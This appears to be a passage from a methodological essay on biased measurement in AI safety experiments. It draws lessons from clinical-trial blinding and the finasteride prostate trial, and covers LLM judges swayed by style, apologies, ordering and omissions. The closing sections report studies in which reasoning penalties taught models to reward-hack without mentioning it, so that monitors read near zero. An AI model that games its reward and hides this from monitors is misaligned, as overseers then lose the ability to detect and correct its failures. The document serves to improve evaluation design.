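The bias also appeared in other types of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports two further reviews by Hróbjartsson's group. For outcomes on a scale, such as a symptom score, unblinded assessors made the treatment look better by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). Monaghan and colleagues give this as a 68% exaggeration of the average effect. For the time until an event, unblinded assessors exaggerated the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events happen in the two arms, by 27%.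 These percentages describe different quantities, so they do not show that scales are more vulnerable than yes-or-no outcomes.

Assessors do not always favour the new treatment. Some trials for an eye infection compared a new oral form of a drug with a control, the same drug given intravenously. The bias in these trials favoured the control, although for time-to-event outcomes the confidence interval just included no bias. Across the 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average as a correction factor, because nobody can safely predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a single trial.

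There are also reasons to doubt the 36% average. The 12 trials with patient-level data on agreement gave a ratio of 0.76, a smaller bias than the full set. In all 21 trials, the two assessments may have differed in more than the assessor's knowledge of the treatment. For example, the assessors might belong to different professions, or one might examine a wound while the other saw a photograph of it. These differences did not clearly affect the results. An AI experiment can better isolate the effect of knowing the arm by giving the same judge the same transcript with and without that information.

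### Comparisons between different trials

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so most research on blinding compares separate trials. Researchers start with meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of the same treatment for the same condition. Within each meta-analysis, they compare the results of trials with and without blinding, and then they average the differences across meta-analyses.

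This approach often finds no difference. Page and colleagues combined four such studies of assessor blinding and found an average ratio of 1.01, where 1 would mean no difference. But they pooled subjective outcomes with objective ones, which an assessor's opinion can hardly affect, so the average might have hidden a bias in the subjective outcomes.

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, weakens that explanation. It covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses and examined the blinding of patients, carers and assessors separately. When a publication left it unclear who had been blinded, the researchers wrote to some of the trial authors. Their main analysis of assessor blinding included 397 trials and only subjective outcomes, which should have been the most vulnerable to bias.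 The ratio was again 1.01. They also found no clear average effect of blinding patients or carers. The result surprised them, and they still recommended blinding until others had replicated the study.

Other comparisons between trials have found a bias. Pitre and colleagues combined 12 studies of yes-or-no outcomes and found that treatments looked better in trials without blinded assessors, with a ratio of 0.82. But they rated nearly all the studies in their review as probably or definitely at high risk of bias, mostly because the studies had not adjusted for other differences between the trials. The one adjusted estimate they found was 1.04, based on the same number of trials as MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors.

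Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about side effects, which are closer to the failures counted in a safety experiment, in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*. They matched trials on drug, dose and type of control before comparing them. Blinding assessors made no difference. Trials without blinded participants had odds ratios for harm that were 32% lower on average, which made the drugs look safer, and trials without blinded carers showed the same 32% reduction. These two findings are probably not independent, because each rests on about 80 trials and the two analyses gave identical results for objective outcomes.

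The table collects the estimates for assessors. A ratio below 1 means the treatment looked better, or less harmful, without blinding.

| Source | What it compared | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Same patients, 21 trials | 0.64 | 0.43–0.96 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Assessments within the same trials, 83 trials | 0.86 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, 12 studies | 0.82 | 0.71–0.96 |
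| Page and colleagues | Different trials, 4 studies, all outcomes | 1.01 | 0.90–1.13 |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials, subjective outcomes | 1.01 | 0.86–1.18 |
| Xu and colleagues | Different trials, recorded harms | 1.00 | 0.94–1.07 |

Xu and colleagues suggest an untested explanation for why blinding assessors might not matter for harms. Patients and carers often report side effects such as diarrhoea, and a safety panel reviews only those reports, so blinding the panel cannot remove bias already in them. Some trials may also have blinded assessors only for the benefits of the drug. An AI judge that reads only the runs a monitor has flagged is in a similar position to the safety panel.

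### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The results of the two designs conflict less than their main estimates suggest. Any ratio between 0.86 and 0.96 lies within the intervals of both Hróbjartsson's review and MetaBLIND, so a modest average bias would fit both. Chance could explain the difference between the estimates, but there are other possible explanations.

Trials with and without blinding differ in other ways. In the MetaBLIND data, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of preventing staff from foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get. Letting staff foresee this would normally make unblinded trials look more biased. Other differences can hide a bias. Moustgaard and colleagues give the example of trials that imitate routine care, with a broad mix of patients and little control over whether they take the treatment. If such trials tend to find smaller benefits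 and are also less likely to use blinding, the smaller benefits could offset the assessors' exaggeration.

Researchers may also misclassify trials as blinded or unblinded, because publications often leave out who was blind, and blinding can fail during a trial without anyone reporting it. If these mistakes are unrelated to the results, they pull the ratio towards 1, so a study can underestimate the bias from assessors who know the treatment.

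Which trials are available may also skew the estimates. Comparisons between blinded and unblinded trials need meta-analyses that contain both, so they leave out fields where everyone uses blinding because they consider it essential, and may understate the bias. Trials that use both blinded and unblinded assessors are rare and may overstate it. For four of the 25 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found, the published paper was mainly about the difference between the assessors, although the results of these four did not differ significantly from the rest.

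Finally, if some assessors favour the new treatment and others distrust it, the average bias could be close to zero even though many individual trials give biased results. MetaBLIND tried to measure how much the bias varied between trials but did not have enough information to do so.

The studies of the same patients are more informative than the comparisons between trials for someone designing a single experiment, because they isolate how the assessor's knowledge of the treatment affects what is recorded. They show that this knowledge can bias results substantially. The comparisons between trials are a good reason not to assume that every unblinded result is exaggerated by a third.

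### Where judgement enters

Knowing the treatment can change a label only if the assessor has some discretion over it. An assessor who hopes a drug works can hardly record a dead patient as alive, but can easily decide that a borderline wound has healed. Subjective outcomes should therefore be affected most.

Some evidence suggests that a lack of blinding causes more bias when outcomes are more subjective, but the question is not settled. In Hróbjartsson's review, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a large study reported by Page and colleagues, trials without double blinding exaggerated effects by 23% for subjective outcomes and showed little sign of bias for deaths. MetaBLIND found no such pattern. Its ratios were 0.94, 1.05 and 1.10 for outcomes with low, moderate and high subjectivity.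 This is, if anything, the reverse of the predicted trend, though the intervals were wide.

An outcome can also involve more judgement than its name suggests. Monaghan and colleagues point out that someone has to interpret the electrocardiogram behind a diagnosis of heart attack. In an AI experiment, a program can compare a protected file before and after a run to check whether it changed. But someone may have to interpret the task to decide whether the agent was allowed to change the file, and has to interpret the agent's text to decide whether it tried to conceal the change. A single failure count can depend on all three decisions.

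### The Cochrane questions, applied to an AI evaluation

Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, has five questions about how a trial measured its outcome. Reviewers answer them separately for each outcome, because a trial can measure deaths well and pain badly. Each question has a close equivalent for AI evaluations.

**Was the method of measuring the outcome inappropriate?** For an AI evaluation, this depends on whether the log, monitor and judge together could detect the failure at all. If the log stores only the commands an agent types, it will not show what a script did after the agent started it. The evaluation could then miss every failure inside a script in both arms, and the safeguard would appear to make no difference. A method that cannot detect the outcome puts the result at high risk of bias, even if the method is the same in both arms.

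**Could measurement or ascertainment of the outcome have differed between the groups?** In an AI safety experiment, the equivalent question is whether a failure had the same chance of being found in either arm. Researchers would need to check whether both arms used the same logging, the same rules for flagging a run and the same time limit, and whether the treatment itself made failures easier or harder to see. In both the headache trial and the invented safeguard experiment, the chance of finding the outcome differed between arms. The tool again assigns a high risk of bias in such cases, even if the assessors were blind.

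In an AI experiment, asking whether the assessors were aware of the treatment means asking whether the judge could tell which arm a run came from. The answer depends on who the assessor is. According to training slides from Cochrane, the assessor is the patient when patients report their own symptoms, and the carer when the outcome is a decision such as sending a patient home. By the same logic, the agent is the assessor if an experiment relies on the agent's own account of whether it broke a rule, and the safeguard is assessing itself if the experiment counts the commands that the safeguard blocked.

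The slides also distinguish intending to blind assessors from succeeding. A drug's distinctive taste, such as zinc's, can reveal the treatment despite a careful placebo. Similarly, an experimenter may try to blind a judge by removing the words "with safeguard" from its instructions, but the agent's written reasons may still reveal the arm. An obvious test is to ask the judge to guess the arm, although Schulz and Grimes caution that in trials a correct guess may reflect a hunch about whether the treatment worked. The tool rates the risk as low if the assessors were blind and the earlier questions had satisfactory answers.

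**Could knowledge of the treatment have influenced the assessment?** In an AI evaluation, this depends on whether the failure definition leaves the judge any discretion. The slides treat an outcome as subjective if it involves judgement and different observers often disagree about it. This suggests testing the definition by having several careful readers label the same runs independently. If they often disagree, knowing the arm could influence the judge's decision. If a program decides by comparing files, there is almost no room for that influence, so the risk is low even without blinding.

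**Is it likely that knowledge of the treatment did influence the assessment?** This depends on whether the judge had a reason to expect or prefer a particular result. The slides list three warning signs: a comparison with no treatment or usual care, assessors who are heavily involved in the rest of the trial, and a highly subjective outcome. All three are present when the engineers who built a safeguard decide whether each run with or without it was a failure, using a vague definition of failure. Outside reviewers comparing two rival safeguards have less reason to favour either. A model judge has no career that depends on the result, but its instructions may describe one arm as the improved version.

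If knowing the treatment is likely to have influenced the assessment, the tool rates the result as high risk. If influence is possible but unlikely, the rating is still "some concerns" rather than low risk, because nobody else can verify what an assessor was inclined to believe. The slides give the example of a trial that used X-rays to assess whether bones had healed. The odds ratio was 0.74 when surgeons who knew the treatment made the assessment and 1.23 when blinded radiologists did. Both intervals included 1, so neither result was conclusive, but the trial's paper reported only the surgeons' figure.

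## Automated judges whose errors depend on the arm

The clinical studies mostly concern assessors who knew which treatment each patient received. A model judge can err more in one arm than in the other even when the arm labels are hidden, because a safeguard changes the text the judge reads.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

To use a language model as a judge, an experimenter writes a prompt containing instructions, a definition of failure, perhaps a few worked examples, the user's request and the output to be judged. The model replies with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and a program extracts the verdict and adds it to the count. Some judges are general-purpose models, and others are smaller models trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Many judges label one output at a time, while others read two and choose the safer one.

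An automated judge's verdict depends on patterns in the text. If the safe answers in a judge's training data usually began with an apology, the judge may treat an apology as evidence of safety. A safeguard that adds apologies, reasons, warnings or extra steps changes these patterns even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

The length of a run alone may change a judge's error rates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* repeats figures from an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of real successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Long runs may differ in other ways, so length itself may not have caused the drop. If it did, a safeguard that makes an agent take more steps would seem to reduce the agent's usefulness more than it does, and engineers might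 reject the safeguard as a result.

### Style and tone

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether style alone affects judges that look for harmful outputs. They took 100 model outputs, half of them harmful according to human labels, and had another model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. People who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed which outputs were harmful.

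The bulleted lists had little effect on the four judges, but the stories had a large effect. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, missed 12% of the harmful outputs in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. The table applies the published error rates to an invented comparison in which 20% of outputs are harmful in both arms and the treatment's only effect is to make the model write in a storytelling style. Each cell lists the original style first, then the storytelling style.

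| Judge | Harmful outputs missed | False alarms | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12%, 36% | 22%, 14% | 35%, 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50%, 70% | 10%, 4% | 18%, 9% |
| WildGuard | 2%, 12% | 12%, 6% | 29%, 22% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4%, 2% | 12%, 18% | 29%, 34% |

If a company gave its chatbot a more literary personality, the chatbot would therefore seem safer according to three of the judges and more dangerous according to LLaMA Guard. Each error rate is based on only 50 outputs, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. For example, LLaMA Guard's higher false-alarm rate comes from three extra mistakes.

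Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text to the outputs, as someone trying to deceive a judge might. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original outputs, then missed every harmful output. An ordinary safeguard could have a similar but milder effect if it made the model surround its answers with safety advice.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how tone affected eleven judges that chose the safer of two outputs. In one test, the two outputs were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. Nine of the eleven judges clearly preferred the apologetic version. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the share of comparisons that the apologetic version won exceeded the share it lost by 98 percentage points.

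That figure comes from an artificial situation in which the apology is the only difference between the outputs. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared outputs from two models, then added an apology to every output from one of them. This raised that model's share of wins by up to 15 percentage points, and by at least 10 points with five of the judges. With one judge, Command R, the apology lowered the model's share by 8 points.

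Safety training often teaches a model to apologise when it refuses. If the trained model sometimes apologises and then complies, most of these judges would make the training look more effective than it is, and Command R would make it look less effective. The distortion would usually be smaller than in the test, because training would not add an apology to every output. All eleven judges are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models, although larger models in the study were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones.

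The order of the two outputs mattered even more in the realistic test. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, favoured whichever output came second, with a shift of up to 29 points. This would bias an experiment that always put the treatment arm's output second. In their other tests, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant dealt with this by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

A judge may also favour text written by its own model. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* lists this as a known cause of unequal accuracy between arms. An experimenter who uses a new model to judge itself against its predecessor may therefore overstate the improvement.

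### Different models and repeated attempts

One model's outputs can also be harder for a judge to classify than another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this for attacks meant to make models produce harmful text, using 100 harmful requests, four openly available models and five attack methods. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four automated judges on a subset of the outputs. For each combination of model and attack, the subset had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so guessing would be right half the time.

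The judges did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. When the researchers sent undisguised harmful requests, the HarmBench judge correctly labelled 45% of one model's outputs and 58% of another's. Changing the cut-off for calling something harmful would not have helped much. Another judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 for one model, depending on the attack, on a measure that covers every possible cut-off. A score of 0.5 on that measure is chance.

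This would bias a comparison between two models, or between the same model before and after safety training if the training changes how the model writes. The direction of the bias depends on whether the judge raises more false alarms about the new version or misses more of its harm. The study didn't test any safeguards, so it doesn't show which error is more common.

The direction of the bias is clearer in comparisons between attacks. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 altered versions of the same request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the outputs. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, and its mistakes are independent. If all the outputs are harmless, a single attempt would produce a false success 0.1% of the time, but 1,000 attempts would produce at least one 63% of the time. The judge's error rate per request therefore rises with the number of attempts,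 even though its error rate per output stays the same.

In one of the study's comparisons, this repeated attack had the highest recorded success rate, but it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that people confirmed). An agent experiment could have a similar problem if a safeguard blocks commands and the agent keeps trying new ones. The judge would then have more chances to raise false alarms in the treatment arm, which would make the safeguard look worse than it is.

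### When people check only the flagged outputs

To save money, *A Coin Flip for Safety* first ran an automated judge, StrongREJECT, on every output and had people label only the outputs it flagged as harmful. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal.

People judged 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the flags were false alarms. The paper swaps the two percentages and gives 78% as the harmful share. But it also reports that labels became less common as severity increased, which fits the counts.

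These labels cannot show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the outputs it had passed. The other judges' accuracy on this sample is also hard to interpret, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output in it and the easy refusals were excluded. Suppose a judge correctly labels 9,000 plain refusals and about 55% of another 1,000 outputs that StrongREJECT flagged. Its accuracy on the flagged outputs is close to chance, but its accuracy on all 10,000 is 95.5%. The study's results are therefore compatible with the high accuracy that developers report for their judges. The selection could also make the judges look better at detecting harmful outputs than they are, since every harmful output in the sample was obvious enough for StrongREJECT to catch.

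An experimenter who checks only flagged runs faces the same limit when comparing two arms. In this invented example, the control arm has 100 true failures, and what happened in the treatment arm has two possible explanations.

| | Control | Treatment, if the safeguard works | Treatment, if it only hides failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Confirmed by a careful reader | 80 | 40 | 40 |
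| Failures among unflagged runs | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| True failures | 100 | 50 | 100 |

A reader who checks every flag will find that 80% are correct in each arm, and that the treatment arm has half as many confirmed failures. These findings fit equally well whether the safeguard works or only hides failures. Only the unflagged runs can distinguish the two explanations, and failures are rare there. In a random sample of 100 unflagged runs from the treatment arm, the reader should expect about one missed failure if the safeguard works and about six if it only hides failures.

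### What the instructions tell the judge

The prompt around the output can also change a judge's verdict. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair et al., 2026) gave three judges the same 1,520 responses under different instructions. The responses included good answers, refusals, plainly harmful answers and ambiguous ones. One version of the instructions was neutral, and the others said that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

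In the largest case, the share of ambiguous responses that a judge called unsafe fell from 33.1% under the neutral instructions to 23.3% when the instructions mentioned release to millions of users, although one might have expected that wording to make the judge stricter. Chance may have contributed, because this was the largest difference among 72 comparisons on two safety benchmarks and came from the only judge that the researchers ran with random sampling on.

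The overall pattern is weaker. In the paper's full results for those benchmarks, 46 of the 72 changes were towards leniency, 16 were towards strictness and 10 were zero. The average change for each judge and wording ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points towards leniency, but the paper's summary reports 2.2 to 3.5.

This would bias an experiment in which the judge's instructions describe the treatment arm as a candidate for release and the control arm as an old version. The candidate would probably look safer than it is. Hiding the arm from the judge would prevent that, but using the same release wording for both arms might still leave some bias. In the largest case, the judge became more lenient towards ambiguous responses but not towards plainly harmful ones, which it called unsafe 73.5% of the time under neutral instructions and 74.0% when the instructions mentioned release. A safeguard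 that turned plain harm into ambiguous harm would therefore look more effective under the release wording.

Reading a judge's explanations might not reveal the problem. One of the judges wrote its reasoning before each verdict, and Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for words about retraining, shutdown, release or other consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgments, although a keyword search could miss an indirect reference.

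### Missing information

Omissions may be especially hard for a model judge to detect. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied judges that check AI-written medical notes against consultation transcripts. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. The copy left out a fact in 298 pairs and contained false or altered information in the other 202.

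Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge, which differed in their instructions, answer format and number of votes. When the flawed note contained false or altered information, the judges ranked it below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. When it was missing information, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. They did no better when given a single note without a correct copy for comparison. The version that ranked best flagged 8.3% of notes with missing facts and 6.5% of notes with no errors. A judge that Fox and colleagues run in production ranked only 52% of the pairs with missing information correctly.

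Their explanation is that a false statement gives the judge something to look up in the transcript, whereas a missing fact leaves no text to check. Results improved when they had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version still caught only 37% of the notes with missing facts, and it wrongly flagged 6% of correct notes.

This weakness could distort a test of honesty training. If a company trains an agent to stop making false claims in its final reports, the agent might learn to leave out its mistakes instead. A judge that compares the reports with the logs would then record fewer failures, and the training would look more successful than it is. The effect could be large, because the version of the judge that flagged 8.3% of notes with missing facts caught 51% of false statements in a separate set of medical texts, with a 10%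 false-alarm rate. The texts and false-alarm rates differ, so the two figures give only a rough idea of the gap.

Human readers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they often missed both.

### Would a panel of judges solve the problem?

A common response to unreliable judges is to use several and take a majority vote. This works well when their mistakes are unrelated, because the other judges can outvote the one that is wrong. But judges often make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data.

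In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges agreed almost unanimously about some kinds of request and were still usually wrong. Three of them were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that all the other judges had mislabelled. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in errors. Of 84 items where one judge was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models repeated the wrong answer on 73.

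*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* shows mathematically that asking the same judge several times can even widen the gap between arms. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of catching any given failure in the control arm and a 40% chance in the treatment arm. If the experimenter takes the majority verdict of three answers that vary independently, those chances become 78% and 35%, and the gap grows from 30 points to 43. The majority verdict matches the judge's more likely answer more often than a single verdict does, so catch rates above 50% rise and those below 50% fall. If the judge starts at 95% and 80%, the same procedure narrows the gap from 15 points to about 10.

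Panels can help if their members have opposite biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three judges partly for that reason, and it resisted superficial changes better than panels of only large or only small models. But it still favoured apologies and was sensitive to the order of the outputs. An experimenter would also need to know each judge's biases before choosing such a panel.

### Is high agreement with people enough?

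To show that a judge is reliable, developers usually report how often it agrees with human labels. Like overall accuracy, agreement is an average that can hide unequal errors. In the study by Eiras and colleagues, WildGuard's accuracy was 93% on the original outputs and 91% on the stories. It missed six times as many harmful outputs in the stories, but its accuracy barely changed because it also raised fewer false alarms. In the invented comparison above, these errors make a change of style appear to prevent nearly a quarter of failures.

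A judge may also agree with people for the wrong reason. If most of the safe outputs in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will score well. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that agreement with people did not predict resistance to such cues. Of the individual judges, Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often, at 71%, but it strongly preferred apologetic copies of outputs. Command R Plus had one of the lowest agreement rates, at 62%, and was almost unaffected by apologies.

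Agreement is even less informative when failures are rare. Reynolds (2026) compared a model judge's labels for 54 outputs with his own in a pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*. On whether the model had followed the applicable policy, the judge agreed with him for 88.9% of the outputs, but a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed for 85.2%. The model judge found only three of the seven violations, even though its prompt described the expected behaviour for each case. A stronger judge found six with these descriptions and three without them. The pilot used only 18 test cases and one human labeller, so these rates are very uncertain.

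## Interventions that change how visible a failure is

A safeguard can mislead a judge by changing the text around a failure. Some treatments also change the evidence of the failure itself, or the signal that prompts anyone to look for it. Identical measurement tools and blind judges do not help in these cases, because the evidence differs between the arms before it reaches them.

### A drug that alters its own test

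The best-documented case is the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which tested whether finasteride, a drug that shrinks the prostate, also prevents prostate cancer. Men took finasteride or a placebo for seven years, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial included 18,882 men, according to *The effect of finasteride on the prostate gland in men* (Coltman, 1999), a letter from the group running it.

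Doctors usually find prostate cancer in two steps. A blood test measures PSA, a prostate protein, and a high reading leads to a biopsy, in which needles remove small samples of the gland. The drug finasteride affects both steps. It roughly halves PSA, so fewer men taking it would reach the usual threshold for a biopsy, which would make the drug look better than it is. It also shrinks the gland, whose median volume at biopsy was 25.5 cubic centimetres with finasteride and 33.6 with placebo. The same number of needles therefore samples a larger share of the gland and is more likely to hit a tumour, which makes the drug look worse.

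The investigators planned for finasteride's effect on PSA. Their laboratory multiplied the readings of men on the drug by 2, and later by 2.3, so that it would recommend biopsies to about the same number of men in each arm. At the end of the seven years, they also offered a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA. Neither measure corrected for the drug's effect on prostate size.

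A much smaller study by Cote and colleagues (1998), also titled *The effect of finasteride on the prostate gland in men*, had already caused alarm. The researchers randomly assigned men with high PSA and a clear biopsy to finasteride or observation, and repeated the biopsies after a year. According to Coltman's letter, they found cancer in 30% of the finasteride group and 4% of the observation group. Every man had the second biopsy, so lower PSA cannot explain the gap. Gland size might explain it, although the needles sampled the outer zone, which finasteride shrinks less than the centre. Chance might also explain it, since the percentages represent about eight men in the finasteride group and one in the observation group.

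Thompson and colleagues published the main trial's results in 2003. High-grade cancers have the most abnormal-looking cells and are the most likely to kill.

| | Finasteride | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the analysis | 4,368 | 4,692 |
| All prostate cancers | 803 (18.4%) | 1,147 (24.4%) |
| High-grade cancers | 280 (6.4%) | 237 (5.1%) |
| High-grade, found during the trial | 188 | 148 |
| High-grade, found by end-of-study biopsy | 92 | 89 |

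Finasteride seemed to prevent a quarter of all prostate cancers while raising the rate of dangerous, high-grade ones by about a quarter. But 40 of the 43 extra high-grade cancers turned up during the trial, mostly after a suspicious PSA reading or physical examination. When the investigators offered biopsies to everyone, they found almost the same number of high-grade cancers in each arm.

### How researchers reassessed the high-grade cancers

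The adjustment to PSA had equalised the number of biopsies between the arms, but not how accurately PSA identified the men who needed one. Harmless enlargement of the prostate also raises PSA. Finasteride reduces that effect, so a reading that stays high on the drug is more often due to cancer. In 2006, Thompson and colleagues found that PSA distinguished men with high-grade cancer from the rest better in the finasteride arm. The area under the ROC curve, which summarises accuracy across all cut-offs, was 0.84 with finasteride and 0.78 with placebo.

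Urologists had long known that biopsies find less cancer in large prostates, and *Mechanism underlying the negative effect of prostate volume* describes their dispute about why. Some thought the needles were missing tumours. Others objected that needles should miss small tumours most often, but the tumours found in large glands were disproportionately small. They suspected that large glands produce more PSA, so men who have them are sent for a biopsy early. Either mechanism would make cancer easier to find in men on finasteride.

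The most direct evidence came from men who had their prostates removed, because a pathologist can then examine the whole gland. Lucia and colleagues reported in 2007 that biopsy had correctly identified 70% of these men's high-grade cancers in the finasteride arm and 51% in the placebo arm. The ratio of these sensitivities is about 1.38. Dividing the recorded risk ratio of 1.27 by 1.38 gives about 0.92, which would mean slightly fewer high-grade cancers in the finasteride arm instead of about a quarter more. This correction is rough because men who choose surgery are not typical of the trial.

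In 2008, Redman and colleagues built a fuller model that allowed for differences in who had biopsies and how well PSA worked. They estimated the rate of high-grade cancer at 4.8% with finasteride and 4.2% with placebo, a difference that chance could explain. When they added the data from surgery, the rates became 6.0% and 8.2%, so finasteride, which had seemed to cause high-grade cancer, now appeared to reduce its rate by about a quarter.

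Not everyone accepted this. Fewer than half of the 18,882 men were in the 2003 analysis, and *A tale of two trials* reports that 25.4% of men on finasteride declined the end-of-study biopsy, against 22.8% on placebo. REDUCE, a trial of a similar drug, also recorded more high-grade tumours in its treatment arm, although it scheduled biopsies for everyone. *Prostate cancer incidence among finasteride and alpha-blocker users* found more high-grade cancers among long-term finasteride users in a systematic Finnish screening programme, but those men had not been randomised, and finasteride would have changed their PSA and prostates too. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration added a warning about high-grade cancer to the drugs' labels.

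*Finasteride*, a review of the drug's effects, lists two other explanations. The drug may make low-grade tumours look more abnormal under the microscope, which would be another kind of measurement error. It may also prevent mainly low-grade tumours, which would raise the proportion of high-grade tumours but could not by itself explain why there were 280 high-grade cases instead of 237.

Deaths are a useful check because recording them does not depend on PSA or gland size. By 2019, 42 men in the finasteride arm and 56 in the placebo arm had died of prostate cancer. The difference could be due to chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a large real increase in lethal tumours. Better detection probably explains most of the excess.

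The apparent benefit also depended on how doctors looked for cancer. *5-α reductase inhibitors and prostate cancer prevention* notes that the reduction was only 9% among biopsies prompted by a clinical sign, which are closer to ordinary practice. The cancers finasteride prevented were all low-grade, and a pathology review judged 40% of the trial's low-grade cancers clinically insignificant.

### Penalties on written reasoning

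Like finasteride, a penalty on a model's written reasoning can change both how often a failure occurs and how easily it is detected. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the scoring of a task while defeating its purpose. A model may write that it is going to exploit a flaw in a test. If training penalises such statements, the model can learn to stop hacking or to hack without mentioning it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning records an improvement either way.

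Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which such pressure had reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common over the run, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

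Suppose the 26% is the true rise in hacking. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, the figures would then be:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |

A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning, and nothing else, would record about 10% fewer hacks (1.26 × 63.6 ÷ 88.8 = 0.90), even though the number of silent hacks had quadrupled. Its sensitivity would have dropped from 88.8% to 63.6% without any change to the monitor itself. With a drop that size, true hacking could rise by as much as 40% without raising the monitor's count.

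A cruder monitor might do worse. A search for hacking-related words would have found the 61% fall, which looks like a great success. The 26% rise is also an indirect measure, because it is based on features of the solutions. If training changed how often real hacks show those features, the true rise could be larger or smaller.

The figures compare the start and end of one run rather than two randomised arms, so anything else the model learned in between could have contributed. Google therefore looked at a comparable run with the visibility of the model's thoughts removed, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on reasoning thus probably caused the fall in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence about the 26% rise, because a model can learn to hack more during training without any pressure on its reasoning.

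Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same problem in 2025, when they trained a reasoning model on coding tasks. Before they added any penalty, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the hacks they were tracking, and one that saw only its actions caught 60%. They then made the first monitor's verdict part of the reward. Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise the result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, writing that the penalty can suppress visible evidence of the behaviour faster than it suppresses the behaviour.

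In Zhou and Tao's own experiments, a low monitor score after such training was compatible with very different behaviour. They trained a small model on programming problems with a flaw it could exploit, and penalised it according to a monitor's score. With two of their monitors, the median score at the end was zero in every run, but the model hacked in 9% to 94% of its attempts, depending on the run. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed. With one of these monitors, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average score. There were only three runs per monitor, too few to show how often each result would occur.

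Zhou and Tao could tell these runs apart because they also tested the programs on cases the model had not seen. Training on the monitor's score gave the model no direct way to change the results of those tests. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls a failure incidentally invisible if the existing signals would reveal it but nobody has built the right monitor, and structurally invisible if none of those signals could reveal it, so that researchers need another kind of measurement. Silent hacks are structurally invisible to an experimenter who stores only the reasoning, but they may be only incidentally invisible to one who also stores the programs.

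### When monitoring is the treatment

Some experiments test monitoring itself. A company might ask whether its agents break fewer rules when they know they are being monitored. Monitoring can deter failures, which lowers the true count, but it can also detect more of the failures that remain, which raises the recorded count. Comparing recorded failures in monitored and unmonitored runs mixes these two effects.

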